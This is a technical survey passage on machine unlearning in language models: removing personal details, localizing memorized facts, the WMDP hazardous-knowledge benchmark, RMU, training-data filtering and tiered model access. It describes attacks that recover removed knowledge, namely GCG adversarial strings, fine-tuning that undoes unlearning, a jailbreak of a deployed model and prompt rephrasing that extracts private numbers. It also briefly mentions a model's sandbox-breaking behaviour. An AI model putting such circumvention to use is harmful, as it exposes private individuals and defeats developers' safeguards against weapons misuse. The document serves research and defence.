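Public figures resemble songs, since many pages repeat the same facts about them in slightly different words, but a private person may appear on only two or three pages. A developer that still has the training data may be able to find all of those pages. Attribution also works best when few documents support a fact.

Rare data is also less likely to be memorized. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted invented biographies, book passages and other texts in the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, repeating some of them up to 256 times. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. A password that appears once is more at risk in a small corpus than in a large one. The developer should therefore test whether the model can reproduce a person's details before putting her pages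 into a forget set.

Searching for a person's data is in some ways harder than searching for lyrics, which have a fixed wording. Pages can state where the person works in many different wordings, and a search for their name also finds other people. Their street and employer appear in documents unrelated to them, much as a song's stock phrases appear elsewhere. Including those documents in the forget set could make the model forget the street.

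Like the 50-token rule, CleanSlate's threshold does not suit short personal facts. A model trained on no text about a woman could easily give her blood type a probability far above 0.001, so comparing it with the probabilities of false values, as WikiMem does, would be more informative. Nobody could guess a ten-digit phone number, so a probability of 0.001 is strong evidence of memorization unless the prompt contains a similar number.

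CleanSlate's method of measuring collateral damage is easier to apply to personal data. UNDIAL left the models' general abilities intact but suppressed most of the extractable text in works outside the request, so a developer who ran only the usual ability tests would have missed the damage. To check for similar damage after removing one person's data, a developer should question the model about people with the same name, employer or home town.

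## Finding the parameters that hold a leaked detail

Searching the training data can show where a leaked detail came from. A developer can also search the model for the parameters that produce the detail and try to change only those. Researchers call this search localization. Unlearning would be much easier if a phone number, for example, depended on a few parameters that did little else, but the evidence that models store details this way is mixed.

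### Scoring and switching off neurons

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A neuron in the feed-forward part is a number that the model computes from the text and multiplies by a fixed list of parameters:

output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

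Here h₁ is the activation of the first neuron and v₁ is its list of parameters. Setting h₁ to zero removes everything v₁ contributes. In early work on "knowledge neurons", amplifying a few activations made a model more likely to complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin".

In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for "privacy neurons" in the same way. They used BERT, a 2018 model that fills in blanks instead of writing text, fine-tuned on the Enron emails. DEPN is now mainly of historical interest, but its steps are easy to follow.

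DEPN sets a neuron's activation close to zero and raises it to its normal value β in 20 equal steps. At each step it calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the log-probability of the private string rises with the activation:

score = β × average gradient over the 20 steps

Suppose a neuron's normal activation is 2 and DEPN uses only four steps, with gradients of 0.3, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 1. Switching this neuron off would lower the string's log-probability by about 1, cutting its probability to roughly 37% of the original value. The last gradient alone would give a score of only 0.2, because the neuron's effect has almost levelled off near its normal activation.

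DEPN then sets the highest-scoring neurons to zero. If the developer wants to remove several strings at once, DEPN uses the scores to select neurons for each string, then sets to zero the neurons selected for the most strings.

Wu and colleagues measured leakage of phone numbers by exposure. They ranked the real number among all possible numbers by probability and calculated:

exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank)

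Each point of exposure lost means the real number's rank has doubled, so an attacker would need twice as many guesses. The measure of damage was perplexity on other emails, which is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. Lower is better, and it was 3.07 before any edit.

| Numbers to remove | Neurons switched off | Exposure before | Exposure after | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
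| 20 | 200, chosen by DEPN | 15.54 | 9.78 | 3.11 |
| 20 | 200, chosen at random | 15.54 | 12.48 | 3.07 |
| 100 | 500, chosen by DEPN | 12.46 | 10.47 | 3.33 |
| 1,000 | 2,000, chosen by DEPN | 8.32 | 8.03 | 3.81 |

DEPN made an attacker's search for the 20 numbers about 54 times as long, but switching off random neurons made it about eight times as long. On the logarithmic exposure scale, more than half of the reduction therefore did not depend on finding the right neurons. With 1,000 numbers, DEPN did more damage and removed almost nothing.

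The protection also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With "Contact me at", the phrase that introduced the numbers in the training emails, exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77. With "You can call me at", it fell only from 13.04 to 12.84. An attacker could therefore get around most of the protection by rephrasing the prompt, although Wu and colleagues describe these results as robustness to different prompts. Their results for names are hard to interpret because they report values of 1.21 and 1.15 on a measure that cannot exceed 1.

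*SIMU* (2025) notes that most research on localized unlearning used models like BERT, and that researchers have hardly explored whether it transfers to models that write text. *Proactive Privacy Amnesia for Large Language Models* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DEPN is slow on large amounts of data and may delete too many neurons.

Kuo and colleagues limit the edit to particular tokens instead of particular parameters. They look for the token after which the rest of a detail becomes much easier to predict. In one phone number, this was the first digit after the area code. Their method applies gradient ascent to that token only, then trains the model on a made-up number to repair the damage. It stopped all phone number leaks in their tests on LLaMA models fine-tuned on the Enron emails, but reduced their risk score for home addresses by 9.8 to 87.6%. A developer using it should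 check that the made-up number doesn't belong to somebody else.

### From a list of leaks to an edit

In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) audited models for leaked details, removed those details and audited the models again. They tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and two smaller GPT-Neo models, all trained on the Pile. From that data they collected 3,333 email addresses, 4,503 phone numbers and 4,550 web addresses, which can contain login details.

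The audit prompted each model with the 50, 100 or 200 tokens that preceded a detail in the training data and checked whether the detail appeared in the next 100 tokens of output. With 200 tokens of context, GPT-J leaked 866 of the 12,386 details. A second attack used only short prompts containing a person's name or another identifier and extracted far fewer details.

The prompt and leaked detail from each successful attack formed an entry in the forget set. Private Memorization Editing (PME) then changed the model so that the same prompt produced a placeholder such as "mail@domain.com".

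PME begins with the internal representation from which the model predicts the next token. It adjusts this representation until it predicts the placeholder, then divides the required change among the layers. A layer's share depends on how closely the running total of feed-forward outputs up to that layer, xₗ, points in the same direction as the final total, x_L:

share of layer l ∝ (xₗ · x_L) / (x_L · x_L)

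For example, if the final total is (3, 4) and the running totals are (1, 0) after layer 1 and (1, 3) after layer 2, the two results are 3/25 = 0.12 and 15/25 = 0.60. Layer 2 gets five times as much of the edit as layer 1. However, its running total includes layer 1's output, so this doesn't show that layer 2 stores five times as much of the detail. PME edits every layer, so it can be used without knowing which one holds the leak.

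Finally, PME calculates the change to each layer's feed-forward parameters in one step:

Δ = (V* − V₀*) K*ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹

K* contains the feed-forward activations for the leaking prompts, V₀* the outputs they currently produce, and V* the target outputs for PME's edit. K₀ contains activations for ordinary Wikipedia text. The formula changes a parameter less when ordinary text uses it more heavily. For example, with one parameter, a leaking prompt's activation of 1 and a desired output change of 2, the parameter changes by 2/(1 + 1) = 1 if K₀K₀ᵀ is 1. If ordinary text uses the parameter more and K₀K₀ᵀ is 9, it changes by only 2/(9 + 1) = 0.2.

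Ruzzetti and colleagues compared PME with MEMIT, an earlier method that edits a preselected group of layers, and with an adapter that attaches a correction to one layer and leaves the parameters unchanged. The table shows how many details GPT-J leaked when they edited each type separately. They used only the 200-token prompts for editing.

| Detail and prompt length | Before | PME | MEMIT | Adapter |
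|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, 200 tokens | 537 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Email addresses, 100 tokens | 476 | 1 | 1 | 386 |
| Phone numbers, 200 tokens | 161 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Phone numbers, 100 tokens | 125 | 3 | 2 | 121 |
| Web addresses, 200 tokens | 168 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Web addresses, 100 tokens | 148 | 3 | 23 | 139 |

The adapter seems to work very well with the prompts used for editing but hardly at all with half as much context. A re-audit that reused the forget set's prompts would have missed this failure. PME was less thorough on the smallest model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, which still leaked 16 of 75 web addresses.

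Ruzzetti and colleagues also edited all three types together. Across the three prompt lengths, GPT-J's leaks fell from 2,179 to 5 with PME and to 20 with MEMIT. (Their summary gives the starting total as 2,655, apparently because it counts 476 email leaks twice.) Leaks from the prompts based on a name or other identifier fell from 114 to zero with PME.

The model kept most of its abilities. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.88 to 10.89, and accuracy on three tests of everyday reasoning stayed the same. On one version of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, perplexity rose from 5.96 to 6.48. Ruzzetti and colleagues used only 500 examples per test, so they could have missed small losses.

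They also looked for newly exposed details, the problem that Borkar and colleagues found after deleting data and retraining. At each prompt length, the edited model produced 54 to 74 new strings that looked like personal details, but none was correct. This is encouraging, but the attack mostly made one attempt per detail with greedy decoding, and repeated random sampling might have found more.

PME needs the original training text, so a company that adapts someone else's model usually can't use it. It also works only for details with a recognisable form. A developer could replace an email address with a placeholder, but there is no obvious placeholder for an account of someone's divorce.

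### Where a fact is and where an edit works

MEMIT's developers chose its layers using causal tracing, a method meant to find where a model carries a fact. An experimenter first runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then repeats the noisy run but copies in the internal results of a few layers from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those layers carried information about the city.

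Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing helps to choose where to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J could reproduce, then tried to replace each with a false one at each of nine layers. If tracing helped, edits should have worked best at the layers where tracing had shown the strongest recovery for that fact.

Tracing results had almost no relationship to editing success. For ROME, the single-layer method that preceded MEMIT, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding each fact's tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, success was slightly lower for facts with strong traces.

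ROME succeeded at nearly every layer, which left little variation in editing success for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including the one closest to unlearning, which is to erase the true answer without inserting a false one. In every case, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in others. Tracing shows which layers carry a fact during a normal run, while an editor needs to know where a change would alter the answer. Both kinds of information can be useful even if they point to different layers. The study covered short English statements and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it measured only whether the output changed.

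### Finding the neurons behind memorized text

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested localization without relying on editing. In their first test, they chose a small random set of feed-forward neurons and trained only the parameters attached to them until the model had memorized a new sentence. They repeated this for 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as a coronavirus variant. They therefore knew the correct neurons and could check whether five localization methods found them.

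The most successful method, Hard Concrete, learns an on/off switch for every neuron and is trained to leave as few on as possible while the model still recalls the text. On Pythia-6.9B, with 0.1% of neurons used for each sentence, the 0.5% of neurons it ranked highest included 82.3% of the correct ones. Integrated gradients, the scoring method that DEPN adapts, found 39.6%, and random choice would find 0.5%.

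The second test used text that the models had memorized during their original training. Here nobody knows the correct neurons, so Chang, Thomason and Jia switched off the ones each method selected and checked what the model forgot. Switching off 0.5% of neurons in Pythia-6.9B had these effects:

| Method | Fall in accuracy on the target text | Fall on other memorized texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
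| Integrated gradients | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Random neurons | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

These methods find neurons that help the model recall a leaked detail, but many of those neurons also support other texts. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one mailing address damaged the model's memory of other addresses. Either the method used, Hard Concrete, failed to separate that address's neurons from the others, or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. If the neurons are shared, no method could remove one address by switching off neurons without damaging others.

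The memories were also spread over many layers. Removing a few neurons from each layer worked better than removing the same total from a single layer, except for an early layer where removing neurons damaged memorized texts in general.

All these searches covered only the feed-forward parts. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) instead looks for memorization in the attention parts of Pythia models, because attention links the beginning of a memorized text to its continuation. A list of privacy neurons may therefore leave out much of the mechanism.

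### When the right location is known

Later research has weakened the case for localized unlearning but has not settled the question. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used controlled experiments to test the assumption that identifying and changing specific parameters effectively removes unwanted knowledge. They concluded that the assumption does not hold.

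In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified feed-forward parameters that encode particular concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these parameters, but directly disabling the parameters removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. Broad concepts may be easier to locate than one person's phone number, though, because they appear in far more training text.

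In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested localization on personal data by deciding in advance where a model would store it. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Text about each group could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible parameters, while ordinary text could change any of them. The people to forget came from three of the groups and the people to retain from the rest.

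They then applied three unlearning methods and checked which parameters had changed. They measured this by the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen parameter from the forget groups' share gets a higher change score than one from outside it. SimNPO, the method that Jha and colleagues used on songs, suppressed email addresses in the smaller model most effectively, but its AUC was only 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which are designed to locate knowledge before removing it, did no better.

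For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues gave plain gradient difference the correct locations and let it change only those parameters. Its AUC was unsurprisingly high, at 0.915. More importantly, it suppressed the email addresses about as well as SimNPO and did less damage to the model's general abilities. When they trained the edited models further on other people's details, the model edited this way also leaked the fewest of the removed addresses.

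Hase and colleagues measured only whether an edit changed the output, so both findings can be true. A developer may be able to suppress an answer by editing any of many places in the network, but the removal may last longer if it changes the parameters that hold the answer.

Boglioni and colleagues' evidence for this has limits. SimNPO resisted the additional training just as well for phone and driver's licence numbers. The main comparison doesn't include gradient difference without the known locations, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from using those locations. The forget and retain sets always contained different kinds of detail, such as email addresses in one and phone numbers in the other, because some methods worked poorly otherwise. Real requests often require removing one person's email address while keeping another's, which is harder.

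The model itself may matter as much as the choice of parameters. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested three unlearning methods on the same data and varied only the model. With all three, unlearning the target did less damage to other knowledge in models whose representations of different knowledge overlapped less. This fits the results for mailing addresses, since finding neurons more accurately won't separate two addresses that share them.

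### What localization adds to an audit

A developer can stop a known leak without knowing where the model stores the detail. Ruzzetti and colleagues edited every layer, using the leaked details and the text that preceded them. Finding more leaks and testing more prompts is probably a better use of time than ranking neurons.

High neuron scores are also poor evidence that the model memorized a detail. Some neurons contribute to every output, including an email address that the model builds from a person's name. DEPN could find high-scoring neurons for Mirela Dosk's address even if the address had never appeared in the training data. An auditor could repeat the scoring with invented names and set aside neurons that score highly for all of them, since these probably help build addresses in general.

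After removal, a developer can see exactly which parameters changed, but in an ordinary model nobody knows which ones should have changed. Comparing the result with another localization method would show only whether the two methods agree. Tests of internal activations can still reveal knowledge that doesn't appear in the outputs, and they don't require a complete map of where the model stores it.

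Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data to chosen parameters during training, so that the developer knows from the start where it is stored. The developer would have to recognise the sensitive text before training on it. This could work for email addresses, which a detector can flag, but not for details that nobody recognised as sensitive at the time. The method also doesn't help with models already in use.

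## Finding hazardous knowledge: the WMDP benchmark and its successors

Knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon is scattered over thousands of mostly harmless texts. An auditor therefore can't look for it as they would for a phone number or a song lyric, where they know what the text looks like and can try to find the page it came from. There is also no affected person who asks for its removal. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has legitimate uses as well as harmful ones. For example, a virologist may need it to develop a vaccine.

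Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, call privacy the most viable application of unlearning because it concerns specific, identifiable data points. For dangerous knowledge, experts must first decide what counts as dangerous. They then run dangerous-capability tests to find out what a model can explain or do, which matters more here than the exact text it can reproduce.

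### Questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Most earlier tests of this kind were private, so outsiders could not use them to compare removal methods. Researchers still use the WMDP questions, although the models in the original experiments are long out of date. *ICCU* (2026) notes that, unlike with TOFU, experimenters don't need to plant the knowledge first, because models already have it from their ordinary training.

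A public list of questions about making weapons would be dangerous, so Li and colleagues distinguished general science, which a model should keep, from hazardous information, which no public test should contain. WMDP tests knowledge that falls between the two. Specialists described the stages of an attack and wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous information, borders on it or is a component of it. They mostly chose offensive knowledge and avoided defensive topics such as laboratory safety.

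At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts looked for sensitive content, and lawyers helped check the whole set against US export controls. The work cost over $200,000.

WMDP is useful as a proxy only if its scores track a model's hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this with a private set of more hazardous biology questions, and found that training a model to unlearn WMDP's topics also lowered its scores on the private set. They treat a low WMDP score as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

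### Why the questions are not the forget set

Li and colleagues used the questions only for testing. Their forget set for biology is a collection of papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for passages about offensive techniques, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10, and kept those rated 9 or higher. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they doubted the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

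Keeping the test questions out of the forget set makes the audit more informative. If the questions were also the forget set, unlearning could make a model fail them while leaving the rest of its knowledge of the subject intact. When the forget set consists of research papers, a lower score shows that unlearning affected more than the exact text it was applied to.

The separation is incomplete in biology, however, because the forget set includes the papers the experts used to write the questions. A model could lose the facts in those papers and keep equally dangerous facts from papers nobody selected. Its score would look as good as if it had lost both, because no question covers the remaining facts.

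*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP's papers and passages as the forget set and the questions as the test, as Li and colleagues intended. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) instead divides the questions at random, using 80% to find and change the relevant parts of the model and the other 20% for the final test. The test questions are new to the procedure, but they share topics, format and writers with the rest, so a low score might mean only that the model has become bad at answering WMDP questions.

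The forget set is also sensitive. It gathers the material that a developer wants a model to unlearn, so an attacker could use it to teach the model that material again. Researchers have to apply for access to the biology papers.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published a removal method with the benchmark, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Jha and colleagues later tried on songs. RMU changes the activations, the numbers that a layer computes for each token. It trains the model to produce the same large, meaningless activation for all text in the forget set, while its activations for ordinary text stay as they were:

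loss = average of ‖a_new − c·u‖² over forget tokens + α × average of ‖a_new − a_old‖² over retain tokens

Here a_new is the activation in the model being changed, and a_old is the activation in the original. The direction u is random, has length 1, and is fixed before training starts. The number c sets the size of the meaningless activation, and α sets the weight of the retain set. The squared double bars mean the squared distance between two lists of numbers.

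Suppose an activation consists of only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 6.5. The target is then (3.9, 5.2). If a token from the forget set has the activation (1, 2), it adds (1 − 3.9)² + (2 − 5.2)² = 18.65 to the loss, and training reduces this by moving the activation towards the target. If training also shifts the activation of a token from an ordinary article from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the squared distance is only 0.01, but with an α of 1,200 it adds 12 to the loss, so even small side effects on ordinary text are heavily penalised. Li and colleagues chose these values of c and α for Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

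The inflated activations make it hard for later layers to process the text. An earlier version of the method tried to steer the model towards the activations of a novice, but further tests showed that the effect came from the size of the activations and depended little on their direction.

RMU changes parameters in only three neighbouring layers, which saves memory but leaves the contents of the other layers untouched. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

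The WMDP researchers had collected general biology papers and programming texts as retain sets. But RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles, because training on texts too similar to the forget set partly restored the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

### What the models lost

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Guessing would give 25%. MMLU is a general knowledge test with 57 subjects, including those in the last three rows.

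| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
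| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU clearly outperformed the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B. One of them, LLMU, lowered the biology score only to 59.5% and left the model almost unable to hold a conversation.

The overall MMLU score makes RMU look more precise than it was. Zephyr-7B's virology score fell to the level of guessing, but that drop would lower an average over 57 equally weighted subjects by less than half a point. Part of the loss may be intended, because the virology questions overlap with WMDP's topics. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU also removed introductory virology and computer security knowledge. The retain set contained only Wikipedia articles, so nothing in the training distinguished basic virology from hazardous virology.

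Li and colleagues then attacked the unlearned Yi-34B with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that makes a model answer a forbidden question. GCG succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps, but it got only gibberish from the unlearned model, even after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on a GPU. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since they tried one prompt in each field. They also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing.

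### What a low score can hide

The WMDP score also depends on how well a model guesses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer would get 46% of the biology questions right. A model that had lost the relevant facts but could still use such shortcuts might score well above the 25% expected from random guessing. After RMU, all three models scored between 30 and 34%, so RMU probably disrupted their ability to process the questions at all. The gibberish is further evidence of this. Barez and colleagues cite a later analysis that attributes much of RMU's effect to noise introduced when the model detects a hazardous topic.

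O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter tests from WMDP's biology questions. For the first, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. For the second, which has 1,076 questions, the auditor measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, corrected for length, instead of showing it the options together. WikiMem compares a true value with false ones in much the same way.

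These tests reduce guessing, but a low score on them still doesn't prove that the knowledge has left the model. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%, slightly below RMU's 28.2%, while the MMLU score fell by less than a point. The method redirects activations while the model runs and doesn't change the parameters, so anyone who has them can run the model without the redirection and get the original score back.

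O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP also tests only facts. Real misuse might require interpreting images or operating software over many steps. They refer to newer tests with harder questions that combine text and images, and to exercises in which testers act as attackers. These tests are closer to the actual danger, but their results are harder to turn into a forget set. If a model helps a tester plan an attack, the developer learns that its combined abilities are dangerous, but not which texts to remove.

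### Whether the removal lasts

Someone who can train a model further may be able to undo unlearning. Li and colleagues applied an early version of their method to Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned the model on the cybersecurity forget set, and its score recovered. This doesn't show whether the knowledge had survived unlearning, since the model could have relearned it from the forget set.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a more informative experiment with circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that changes the activations for hazardous text so that they no longer point in their original direction. When they fine-tuned the treated models on Wikipedia articles, the protection quickly wore off. General articles can't have taught the models much specialised biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own documents could therefore restore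 access to dangerous knowledge without meaning to.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues sought a more durable solution by removing dangerous biology from the data before training. They had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, then flagged any training document containing at least two of these terms. The stricter version of the filter dropped all flagged documents, about 8.4% of those in the main training phase. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase and kept those it classified as harmless, almost half of them. This gives an idea of how many harmless documents a word list alone would discard.

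They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. On the test that never shows the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the biology that the filter was meant to exclude, whereas earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, as one would expect if the models had never learned it.

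The filtered models did no worse on tests of unrelated abilities. However, O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of that comparison because they overlap with WMDP, so the result is little evidence of how filtering affects medical users. The filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models could answer questions about it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. The researchers add that someone who can find the paper could also read it, so the model might offer limited extra help.

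The team also tried training models on false information about dangerous biology, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. This had no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Developers can't filter the training data of a model they have already trained. An audit can still improve the next model, because a forget set can be used to build a filter, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Several leading developers said in 2025 that they filter harmful material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

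Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text, also filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Researchers later improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody knows how much of the original protection this undid, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

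### Knowledge that is harmless in parts

Even a perfect filter or unlearning method needs a target, and Barez and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully specify which knowledge is dangerous. A capability, unlike a single fact, can arise from many facts that are each harmless. For example, a model that has lost its knowledge of a certain cyberattack may work it out again from what it knows about ordinary programming.

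Removing ordinary knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge would stop people from using a model to derive something dangerous, but the loss would be unacceptable. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of school chemistry, which would have to be removed entirely. When a model infers a personal detail, a developer can at least train it not to state that detail. It is harder to decide which statements to prevent when a dangerous plan can consist of many steps that all look innocent.

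Whether knowledge is dangerous also depends on who uses it. A detailed description of a software flaw helps an attacker exploit it and the software's owner fix it. A model that has unlearned how such flaws work may also introduce them into the code it writes. Barez and colleagues see this as a reason to control who has access to certain knowledge.

They also expect the forget set to need repeated revision as testers discover new ways for a harmful capability to appear. Each round of removal starts from a model that earlier rounds have weakened, so the damage can add up. In this respect, a list of dangerous knowledge resembles a security team's regularly updated list of known attacks more than a removal request.

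### One model with two levels of access

Leading developers generally add safeguards around a model when tests suggest that it could be dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. Both companies acted on inconclusive test results, without proof of danger.

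Anthropic has since gone further and split its most capable model into two products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) states that both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

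The first version of this arrangement dates from June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed risky requests about biology, chemistry or cyberattacks to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that lacked the reasoning ability to complete them. For these requests, users got answers from a model that couldn't do the dangerous part, which is roughly what unlearning is meant to achieve, although nobody had removed anything from Fable.

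The US government imposed export controls after someone found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned in July with a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But Anthropic can see repeated attempts and close the account, which is impossible when attackers run a model on their own computers.

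The safeguards also blocked too many legitimate questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to bar dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before.

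### Restricting access or removing knowledge

The August change shows the main practical advantage of restricting access. A developer that has set the restrictions wrongly can change them within days, whereas a model that has unlearned virology must be trained on it again. The developer also needs no forget set, and a hospital laboratory can keep using knowledge that would be risky in a public chatbot. Because the safeguards check each request, they can also respond to a harmful purpose when every fact involved is harmless, at least if the purpose is visible in the conversation.

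The main weakness is that all the knowledge stays in the model. Safety then depends on the classifier, on vetting users for trustworthiness, and on keeping the parameters secret. A thief who copied the parameters would get Mythos-level ability without the safeguards. Vetting can also exclude people with good reasons to ask, such as students or independent security researchers who don't belong to an approved organisation.

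Unlearning is attractive because it would still protect the public if all these barriers failed. A user who jailbreaks a model can't extract knowledge the model no longer contains. The results for RMU and circuit breaking show that current methods can make an attack harder but don't fully provide this protection. They also have side effects for every user, including the virologist.

The two approaches can work together. In 2024 Li and colleagues proposed that a developer give ordinary users the unlearned model and approved users the original. A jailbreak of the public version would then reveal less. The developer would still have to guard the original, and would also have to maintain two sets of parameters.

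Developers can also use filtering to divide access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the dangerous material and let trusted users connect the model to a database containing that material. The filtered models could still use information from a prompt, which was a weakness in the experiments but would be an advantage here. The work on protein models also describes a method that confines dual-use knowledge to a small part of the parameters during training, as Boglioni and colleagues did with knowledge about invented people. The developer can delete that part to make a public version and keep the complete model for approved users, so both versions come from one training run.

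Developers who publish a model's parameters can't vet the people who download it or withdraw the copies, so they have to deal with dangerous knowledge before release. Current evidence suggests that the effects of filtering the training data last longer than those of trying to remove the knowledge after training.

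## Testing again after removal

After removing something from a model, a developer has to audit the model again, and the second audit is harder than the first. The auditor has to find out whether a detail that no longer appears is gone or only hidden, and check that a detail that still appears isn't just a guess.

### High scores and leaking answers

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass a standard test of forgetting and still reveal most of what it should have forgotten. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on all 200 of TOFU's fictitious authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Microsoft Research brought the study to a wider audience in November with *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

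Gupta and colleagues first measured forget quality, which is the p-value of TOFU's statistical test on truth ratios. A value close to 1 means the test found almost no difference between the unlearned model and one that was never trained on the authors in the forget set. Two of the six methods only add something to the prompt and leave the parameters unchanged. Their forget quality fell below 0.01 when the request covered 20 authors, so the team did not attack them.

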